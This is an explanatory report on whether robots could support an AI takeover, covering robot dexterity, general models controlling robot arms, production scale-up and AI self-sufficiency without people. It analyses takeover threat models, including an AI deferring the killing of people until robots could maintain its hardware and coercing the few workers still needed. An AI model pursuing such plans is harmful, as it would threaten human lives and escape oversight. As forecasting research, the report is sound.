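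Roboticists disagree about whether robots need a sense of touch. In September 2025, Holson published 15 "Humanoid Olympic" challenges, some of which he thought would require force sensing. Within months, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key, using simple grippers and no force sensors. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the gripper's rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the model can infer the force from those images.

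This is a good answer to the claim that vision can't substitute for touch, but it doesn't show that vision is enough. Rivière and Denain report that success on Physical Intelligence's Olympic tasks averaged about 52%, and they suspect that the company trained the robot on the particular locks it opened. A robot can see bread give way under a knife, but a screw about to strip may look the same as one going in properly.

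Another reply is that robots are limited mainly by their control software, and the way they learn supports this. If a person can fold a shirt by operating a robot remotely, the robot's arms and cameras are good enough for the task, and the robot lacks the ability to control them itself. The hardware is also good enough for every skill robots have learned from teleoperated demonstrations, since a person first performed each one through the robot. But this argument covers only tasks that people can do through the robot. Brooks may still be right about tasks where even a skilled operator fails because they cannot feel what the gripper is doing.

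### General AI models at the controls

If control is the main limit, a better model should make the same robot more capable, and in 2026 this happened. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported tests in which general AI models directly moved a simulated arm in a kitchen. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, while a specialised robot model scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had not designed for robots. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, and after five attempts it produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Robocurve, an independent tester, found that success at putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra.

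Astra's scores vary widely with the test. Nvidia researchers measured 74.8% on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, against 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% on the same tasks with a standard amount of computing and 69.2% with ten times as much. On the harder RoboDojo benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, found that Astra's average success rate was 22%, which was still higher than that of all 40 specialised models. It did well on tasks that depended on understanding an instruction, such as solving an equation with blocks, but its success rate on precision tasks was 4%, against 20% for one specialised model.

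*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for real arms on 16 household tasks, grouped by the kind of contact they require. Astra succeeded in 80% of attempts at placing and aligning objects, such as hanging up a hat. On tasks that also required the right force, such as pulling the cap off a marker, it succeeded 48% of the time. It failed all 12 attempts at tasks that required it to let go, take a new grip and continue, such as unscrewing a nut or a bottle cap. With so few attempts, a robot with a true success rate of 20% would fail every one about 7% of the time, but Astra also failed all 12 in a matching simulation. The results fit Brooks's view that force is the hard part, although poor spatial reasoning also caused some failures. A gripper that could turn a cap without letting go would also have made that task easier.

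Speed and cost are also problems. In Nvidia's test, the most successful set-up cost about $36 in computing for each completed task. A cheaper one cost about $2 and succeeded 66% of the time, but took nearly 19 seconds to choose each move, while specialised models need milliseconds. Better software around the model can help. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, then changed the control software but not the model. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 and the median time fell from nearly 17 minutes to 4.

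Berman and colleagues estimate that a walking robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance, while the models they tested could produce one every few seconds. A general model can still direct such a robot if a small specialised controller handles balance, just as a vision-language-action model might handle arm movements. Berman and colleagues therefore warn that tests of a model on its own understate what it could do with a robot, since good controllers are widely available.

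A benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published on 25 November 2026 used this arrangement with a simulated humanoid. All nine models got full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. Grasping was the persistent problem. When the robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it.

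In November 2026, unwire.hk reported that OpenAI had merged its robotics team into its general model groups. OpenAI presents the change as a commitment to robots rather than a retreat. Some researchers expect large general models to replace specialised ones. Others think robots will still need a small onboard model that reacts quickly and keeps working when the internet connection fails.

### The jobs a takeover would require

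Robots in a takeover would have to work outdoors, fight, build and repair. They have made the most progress in moving around outdoors. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks at remote mines, where they work continuously with little human oversight. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, too far away for anyone to steer it as it flew, and a Unitree humanoid walked through snow at -47°C for several hours. Robots are less capable of handling things outdoors, though farms have begun to use them to pick fruit.

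Robots can already do some kinds of fighting. Armed drones carry out precision attacks, usually under remote control. Stanford University's review notes that electronic jamming gives armies a reason to make drones more autonomous, but that people are still evaluating how well highly autonomous weapons work in real operations. Flying into a target is a navigation task, which current robots handle well. Holding a building or guarding prisoners would be much harder.

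In construction, specialised machines can do single steps such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying. Robots do worst in unstructured, constantly changing places such as building sites. They still cannot assemble an IKEA shelf, so they are a long way from being able to wire a house.

Repair is the least developed of the four. Some robots can keep moving with a jammed motor or a missing limb, but they don't fix the damage. The closest examples of repair are narrow, such as ENPIRE's robots learning to install graphics processors and GEN-1's reported vacuum repairs. A general repair robot would have to find the fault, open the machine, undo the fasteners, replace the part and check the result, often on equipment it had never seen before. Astra, the best general model that Yu and colleagues could test in October 2026, did not manage to remove a nut.

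## How fast people could build robots in large numbers

If robots learned to do most manual work tomorrow, there would still be very few of them. A company can copy better software onto all its robots within hours, but each additional robot needs motors, gearboxes and a place on an assembly line. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, another report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly production could grow if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. They assume human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots.

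### Output in 2025 and where the trends lead

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

If the number of humanoids built each year doubled every six months from 16,000 in 2025, it would double 12 times by 2031 and reach about 65 million a year, nearly three-quarters of the number of cars the world makes. Denain and Rivière's extrapolation gives about 75 million humanoids for 2031. Their figure is almost certainly a running total, because their figure of 312 million drones for 2031 is more than four times what the drone trend implies for that year alone. A steady six-month doubling would bring the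 running total of humanoids to about 87 million, which roughly agrees with their figure.

Denain and Rivière call the humanoid extrapolation speculative and the current growth probably anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, so current demand is a poor guide to how many a factory owner would order. Quadrupeds are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection and security. If humanoid output doubled every ten months, as quadruped output has, it would reach about 2.4 million a year in 2031 instead of the extrapolated 65 million.

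The fast trend continued into 2026. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, which Counterpoint counts as 43.1% of the world market. That implies about 22,500 worldwide, close to the 21,300 or so expected if shipments doubled every six months. AgiBot's production rate may have stopped growing since. It made roughly 10,000 robots in the first half of 2026, by the estimate in HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026), and then about 5,000 between late June and September, which is a similar pace.

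### What happened when wars raised demand

Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a sudden jump in demand by comparing how fast production of six goods grew before and after a war caused such a jump. A multiplier of 2.8 means that factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
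| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the normal range of acceleration. Quadruped output, for example, currently grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives about fivefold growth a year, or a doubling roughly every five months. The range excludes the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Excluding drones is a little awkward because they are the only robots in the table.

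Robot production could grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that replaced human workers might be worth far more than tanks, so investors would have a stronger incentive to remove obstacles. But wartime governments could order car makers to build aircraft, and few governments would order companies to build household robots. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

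### Factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. A new factory in most Western countries takes at least two years, but converting a car plant there would take 6 to 10 months. Until the first of these factories opened, output could not rise much above its current trend.

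The factory space needed to build robots is less certain. Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where Agility Robotics makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and hopes to make 10,000. They assume it could reach 6,000 a year, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the figure for car factories. At that density, making ten million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, about as much as 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Companies would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An industry as large as car making could manage this, but the estimates depend on RoboFab making at least 12 times as many robots as it does now.

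### Gearboxes

Parts could run out before factory space does. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a robot's major joints need reducers, gearboxes that trade speed for force. Most humanoids have 20 to 40. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits load-bearing joints such as the thigh, and the fairly basic humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six:

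3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, imply the same limit of 500,000 humanoids a year, since the world makes about 2 million of them a year and each robot needs four. This limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025. It is generous, because it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid.

If there were enough reducers, the next parts to run short would be torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force and position of a joint. Current supplies of these parts would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, though world production is probably higher than public data show. Supplies of cameras, batteries and wiring are far from limiting production.

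Reducer makers can expand more easily than chip makers, because they don't need clean rooms and their machines need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. After a jump in demand, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They expect much of the expansion to come from Chinese manufacturers, which accept lower profit margins and invest aggressively. China is weaker in the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. One German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of them, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

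More capable hands would make the shortage of reducers worse. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If most manufacturers copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Robots dexterous enough to repair other machines might therefore be the slowest to produce in bulk, unless better software let simple grippers do the same work.

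### Estimates for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. The figures are yearly production rates three years after that jump.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
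| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | above 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime comparison alone would have given an estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower range assumes that manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. Drone production can grow sooner because it depends less on purpose-built factories. In Ukraine, for example, small workshops began making drones.

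The date of the jump is an assumption, and the robots described in the previous section are a long way from causing one. If the jump came in 2032, the same reasoning would put these numbers in about 2035, adjusted for whatever manufacturers had built by then. Even ten million humanoids a year would not replace human labour quickly, because billions of people do physical work and building one billion robots at that rate would take a century. A takeover that relied on drones would face much less of a shortage.

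### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, arrives at a number about a hundred times larger. He argues that converted car factories could make around a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. His calculation goes by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each, while a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If conversion wastes half the capacity, the result is

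90 million × (1,500 / 80) × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd expects the robots to find buyers because costs tend to fall as production grows. If each doubling of output cut the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power, a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,000 after a thousandfold increase. He estimates that such a robot could eventually cost less than a dollar per hour of work.

Todd's estimate differs from the one in Epoch's report mainly in how many robots a car factory can make. Todd's figures imply that a plant could make about nine humanoids in place of each car. Denain and Rivière go by floor space, and their figures imply about one humanoid per car. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would produce about 80 million humanoids a year. The rest of the difference comes from the supply of parts, Todd's longer period of up to five years, and how much of the car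 industry switches. Todd assumes all of it does, while ten million humanoids would need about an eighth of its floor space.

Floor space seems a better measure than weight. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple parts such as body panels, whereas a humanoid fits dozens of precise joints into 80 kg. Todd's 840 million robots would need about 5 billion planetary reducers a year, roughly 1,700 times what the world makes now. Todd acknowledges that some part might limit production, and asks readers who know about manufacturing for help.

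One reader replied that factories are rarely the limit. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The reader thought humanoids had more in common with surgical robots than with cars, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. The point about suppliers fits the figures for reducers. But the 20-year estimate looks too pessimistic, because the reader described such machines as hand-built in laboratories, and companies now produce humanoids by the thousand.

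Todd's timetable is also faster than any of the wartime cases. In Epoch's scenario, the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, and output would have to grow about 5.5-fold every year to reach a billion five years later. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, a commenter estimated that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then doubled each year. At that pace, 200,000 humanoids a year would become 16 to 32 million after five years. Todd says that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually, though he thinks advanced AI could shorten that.

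### Production and sales in late 2026

*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has begun "early production" of Optimus in Fremont, California, and plans to ship robots to customers in 2027. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company had installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer". If each Optimus needed six planetary reducers, a million of them would use twice the world's current output.

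Robot sales can fall far short of factory capacity, as they have at UBTECH. At the end of 2025, the company said it could make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year. Zhang (2026) reports that it sold 1,079 that year, counting only robots over 160 cm tall that were neither toys nor remote-controlled. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 921 sales in the next six months. At that pace, the company would sell about 1,800 in a year, less than a third of its stated capacity and far below its annual production target of 10,000.

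The interim report describes those 921 sales as an increase of 1,947% on the first half of 2025, when UBTECH sold only 45 robots. The company must therefore have sold about 1,034 in the second half of 2025, so its sales fell slightly in the following six months. New models due for delivery in the second half of 2026 may reverse this decline.

Some news reports instead credit UBTECH with 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but HK01 reports that 15,202 were smaller models. Revenue in UBTECH's interim report works out at about 2,200 yuan (roughly $300) per small robot and 640,000 yuan (over $90,000), including services, per full-size one. The small ones include desktop robots for schools, so they are not evidence that factories are buying humanoid workers.

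Xpeng, a Chinese car maker, says it has automated more than 80% of the core processes on its humanoid production line, according to Business Today's *Forget car factories*. The company had planned to start mass production by the end of 2026, but in November XPENG (2026) gave the date as January 2027. It had not yet sold any robots, according to BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026), and its first ones will help to sell cars in its own stores.

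A minority of the humanoids sold go to Chinese factories, and UBTECH's founder, quoted by MERICS, says those are still only half as efficient as people. Some Chinese provinces and cities subsidise purchases, so sales overstate what companies would buy at full price. Unitree, AgiBot's main Chinese rival, increased its revenue by 48.5% in the first half of 2026. This was slower growth than before, which the company attributed partly to cooler interest in the industry and more competition, according to The Standard's *Unitree swings to profit of 274m yuan in H1* (2026).

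Price is another obstacle. An industrial humanoid in China costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. MERICS cites an estimate by the brokerage Guotai Securities that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's pay. The estimate assumes one robot does one person's job, so a robot half as fast would have to work two shifts. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of output, as Todd suggests, the price would reach 160,000 yuan after three to five doublings. The world would then be making about 130,000 to 500,000 humanoids a year, and at the upper end of that range it would be running out of reducers.

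## Whether machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without people

People run the world's robot factories and the power stations, mines and chip plants those factories depend on. Machines that gained control could keep people at work, but if they killed everyone, the electricity would soon fail and the machines would stop. Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra (2026) defined it in *Self-sufficient AI*, would not have this weakness because it could keep copying itself indefinitely without people.

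An AI system whose goals required it to survive would have a strong reason not to exterminate people before machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. This gives people only limited protection, because a system could overestimate how well its robots would manage alone, or pursue a goal that didn't require it to survive.

### What would have to keep running

For the first few months, the machines' survival would depend mostly on maintenance. Robots would have to keep power stations fuelled, repair power lines after storms and replace failed parts in data centres. Existing chips could run for years, so losing every chip plant would matter less at first than losing the trains that carry coal. Data centres are probably the easiest of these places for robots to work in, because their owners can lay them out to suit machines and the ENPIRE robots have already learned to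 install graphics processors. Repairing a power line after a tree has fallen on it is much harder, because every job is different.

Making more AIs would require no new hardware at first. Cotra suggests that the AIs could distil themselves into smaller models, so that more copies would fit on the same chips. Once they ran out of such efficiency gains, they would need more chips. Robots would have to dig high-purity quartz out of specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power stations for the finished chips. The equipment for each step wears out, so robots would also have to make parts for lithography machines, mining trucks and other robots. Some mines already use self-driving trucks, but human mechanics still repair them.

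The word "indefinitely" makes Cotra's definition very demanding. The AIs would have to find new materials and energy sources as old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She thinks this would eventually take science far beyond what people know. AIs that ran for 30 years on spare parts and then stopped working would not meet her definition, although they could have killed everyone by then.

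Machines would not have to reproduce the whole modern economy to get started. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research, describes a proposal for robots on the Moon that would first make something like eighteenth-century machines, along with gases, crude alloys and solar cells. Over six manufacturing generations, they would work up to current technology and full self-replication. The proposal's estimate is that this would take "just a few decades". A Moon colony could import whatever it could not yet make, but machines that had killed everyone on Earth would have to rely on stockpiles until they could make everything they needed.

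### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency probably won't arrive on an identifiable day. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) measures progress towards it by the share of a sector's output that would be lost if people stopped working there. For farming, this share has always been 100%. Combine harvesters make farms far more productive, but they would sit idle without farmers. In the table, H is the share of output lost without people and A is the share lost without AI.

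| Milestone | Condition | Meaning | Cotra's rough date for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | H below 100% | AI alone makes some progress, however slow | By about 2028 |
| Parity | H below A | Losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI | About 2030 |
| Supremacy | H below 0 | People get in the way, as they do in computer chess | About 2031 |

These dates come from adding up the intervals Cotra gave in Planned Obsolescence in April 2026: a couple of years to adequacy, a couple more to parity and another year to supremacy. She said she would not be totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy, but she expected a company staffed only by AI agents to get stuck within weeks. It will be hard to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

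Cotra applies the same three milestones to AI production, which covers chip plants, their equipment suppliers, power stations and everything else that goes into making and running AI. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach production adequacy, roughly the point at which it becomes self-sufficient, by early 2036. Her dates leave about five years between AI that does research better without people and AI that can maintain its own hardware. She expects the AIs at that stage to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to control.

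Parity is a less useful milestone for production than for research. If a chip plant could not operate at all without AI, A would be 100%, and the plant would reach parity as soon as it reached adequacy, when it might be producing 1% of its normal output.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee agree that today's robots could not sustain an AI population. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might exist within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Most of their argument concerns robots, but some of Cotra's probability comes from the possibility that superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines. Lee doubts that such technology would come quickly.

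Lee's pessimism comes from watching much simpler robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, and suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance costs and thin profit margins. The example is good evidence that a working robot can take years to become a good business, but weaker evidence about chip plants, whose output is worth far more.

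Once there is a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate if such robots existed and yearly output was doubling every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. At that pace, output would take about 17 years to reach 100 million a year, so her example supports her own forecast less than it appears to.

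A ten-year forecast therefore has to assume faster growth, a need for fewer robots, or a trend that has already begun. Cotra can make some case for the last two. She thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of robots, and factories were already making humanoids at a rate of about 45,000 a year in the first half of 2026. If that rate doubled every year, it would reach about 46 million a year in 2036. Whether those 45,000 robots should count as the start of the trend depends on what limits their usefulness. If the main limit is software, as Cotra believes, an update could make existing robots useful. GPT-6 Astra's gains on ordinary robot arms support her view, while its failure to unscrew a nut and the poor sense of touch in robot hands support Lee's.

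Lee is at least as worried about durability. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot might last a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. He thinks that would make it useless to a business. A self-sufficient population of robots could tolerate such breakdowns if it could do its own repairs. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 140 hours of work, which is a week at 20 hours a day, and another robot needs 14 hours to fix it. Robots would spend about 10% of their working time on repairs, which they could keep up for as long as they had spare parts. If they couldn't do the repairs, the whole fleet would be idle within weeks, and better motors would only delay that. The ability to find and fix faults therefore matters more than durability, and robots are currently very bad at it.

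Lee concedes that very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have, for example, bigger knobs. He says a rapid increase in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

### Tacit knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan have unwritten skills, usually called tacit knowledge, that the textbooks leave out, such as knowing which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

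Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do these jobs because it is profitable. This is a good reply if the AIs have years to learn alongside the workers. In Lee's example, the workers disappear before they have passed on what they know. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for AIs that kill everyone soon, but a smaller one for AIs that wait.

Lee also questions how much profit there is in automating a chip plant. Replacing the staff would save their salaries, but it might not make the plant run much faster, and he suspects that the routine work is mostly automated already. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can supply, and trained staff are scarce outside Taiwan. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, raised the harder problem that the incentive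 may be much weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain, such as the companies that mine the ores. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history together. But robots have far less data to learn from than language models did.

Her other reply is that sufficiently intelligent AIs could relearn the missing skills. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, which would take time even for a brilliant learner. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, discusses Narayanan's view that AI products have to encounter real failures before they can learn from them. A wafer spends weeks or months passing through a chip plant, so an engineer may wait that long to find out whether a change worked. AIs could run many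 experiments at once, but their existing chips, power stations and robots would have to last until the experiments succeeded.

### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot that cannot move. Companies could become extremely productive this way and still need people. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the limit. If a share s of the work stays at human speed and machines do everything else k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

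1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

When s is 1%, the result never exceeds 100, however fast the machines are. A commenter in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies this limit to AI research. The formula assumes that somebody still does the remaining 1%. If nobody does, and the rest of the process depends on it, output falls to zero. An economy could therefore be 100 times as productive as today's and still collapse if people vanished.

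Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If the number is 30 million, automating 99% of their work would leave 300,000 people, and getting down to 1,000 would require automating 99.997%. Cotra cares how many people are needed because a few hundred or a few thousand would be much easier to coerce or recruit than a million. The people who remained would also need food and medicine, which other people now provide. Lee also guesses tens of millions for a society run by AI, but allows that the number could be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

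### Robots that build robots

Robots that could do all physical work could also make more robots, which could then help make the next ones. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, roughly estimates how fast this might happen and divides the process into three stages.

Human workers do the physical labour in the first stage, with AI directing them through phones or other devices. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run companies and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. Tenfold looks too high. The first two factors overlap, because well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers, and twice as many manual workers would need more tools and machines.

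The second stage begins when robots replace the human workers. Factories would make parts for machines that made parts for other machines, so the system as a whole would reproduce without any robot needing to copy itself. Forethought's third stage relies on microscopic machines, whose numbers might double in days or weeks, as fruit fly populations can.

To estimate the speed of the second stage, Forethought asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do six times as much, with a factor of three for working day and night and a factor of two for being more productive than the average worker. Its labour would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would repay that in

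100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

This is too optimistic, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. An owner might spread that cost over ten years. Robots that doubled in number every year would need to double their factories every year too, so they would have to cover the whole cost in one year instead of ten. If f is the share of the robot's price that pays for factories, and D is the doubling time in years, the robots break even when

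240,000 × D = 100,000 × (1 − f + 10f/D)

D is about 1.1 years when f is 20% and rises only to about two years when f is 100%, so the formula agrees with Forethought's range of one to two years. Construction times also support this range over a five-month doubling, which would require new factories to be built within weeks. Denain and Rivière found that even the fastest in China take six to nine months.

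A bigger problem is that the estimate uses American wages, although most humanoids come from China. Guotai Securities estimates that a Chinese worker earns about 80,000 yuan (roughly $11,000) a year. At that wage, a $100,000 robot represents many more hours of human work, which the robots would have to supply. Using $11,000 instead of $40,000 lengthens the payback time from five months to about 18. With factories at 20% of the price, the doubling time becomes about two and a half years.

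The payback calculation also leaves out wear. Working day and night triples a robot's output but also wears the robot out sooner. A car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and few cars last that many miles. If robots took 18 months to replace themselves and lasted only 18 months, their number would never grow.

Forethought's other method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. Forethought cites figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US government's economic statistics agency, that show manufacturing producing $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since $2.6 billion would be only about $200 for each of the roughly 13 million US manufacturing workers. The ratio is the same either way.) At that rate, factories need about two years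 to produce as much value as their own buildings and machines are worth. But much of that output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build a factory, and the capital figure leaves out mines and power stations.

Forethought then assumes that AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. The main text gives a doubling time of "the order of a year", but the appendix gives "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

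Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging from other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots took a year, 100,000 robots would become a billion in just under six years, rather than the 13 years it would take at a steady rate. If the first doubling took two and a half years, reaching a billion would take about 14 years. Both estimates count from when there are 100,000 robots able to do all the necessary work.

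Human industry would probably build robots faster at first than robots could reproduce themselves. Denain and Rivière think factories run by people could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year within three years of a jump in demand, while 100,000 robots that doubled every year would number only 800,000 after three years. Machines would therefore have a reason to let people build most of the first robots.

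### If superintelligence ran the factories

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects robot production to grow much faster if superintelligent AI directs it. He guesses that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, if AI oversees every stage and governments waive their usual rules. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so production would reach that rate in about 2028. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who took the other side in that debate, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

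Output would have to double about every 25 days to grow from 45,000 to a billion a year in 12 months. Converted car plants would help with assembly, but the makers of gearboxes and sensors would have to expand at a similar pace, and many of them would need new factories. Kokotajlo's guess is about five times as fast as Todd's timetable for converted car factories, which was already faster than any of the wartime cases. Superintelligence might find ways around these limits, such as designs that need fewer precision parts, but no one can measure how much it would help, so the speed-up is an assumption.

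### Measurements and assumptions

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US manual worker's pay | About $40,000 a year | Measured |
| Price of a humanoid | $30,000 to $150,000 | Current prices, for robots that can't yet do the work |
| Productivity per hour | Twice an average worker's | Assumed; UBTECH's founder puts current robots in factories at half |
| Working time | Three times a person's | Assumed |
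| Time to build a factory | 6 months to more than 2 years | Measured, with human builders |
| Gain from AI management | 2 to 4 times | Assumed |
| Fall in cost as output grows | Growth rate doubles after 1 to 5 doublings | Measured in other industries, assumed for robots |
| People needed to sustain AI today | Tens of millions | Cotra's guess |

Cotra wants researchers to replace the last of these guesses with a map of the AI supply chain, showing what people and robots each do at every step, including at TSMC and in power stations, and how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. She would count any kind of automation as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would look mainly at the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. If specialised robots spread quickly and humanoids did not, he would take that as a sign that the remaining tasks still needed people.

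Staff numbers alone could mislead, because a chip plant might cut 99% of its workers and still stop within a day if the rest left. A more informative test would be to keep everyone out of a chip plant, a mine or a data centre, time how long it ran, and record which fault stopped it. If such sites could run for months without people, Cotra's forecast would look much more plausible. The test would also have to cover the companies that make the spare parts, since a plant with a full storeroom could run for a long time without being self-sufficient.

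## What brain implants can do for a human user

In a cyborg takeover, a minority of people gain control because implants make them far more capable than everyone else. Almost everyone who has received a brain-computer interface is severely paralysed. The best users can now move a cursor about as well as a healthy person with a mouse, but they still communicate more slowly than healthy people talk.

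### How an implant reads the brain

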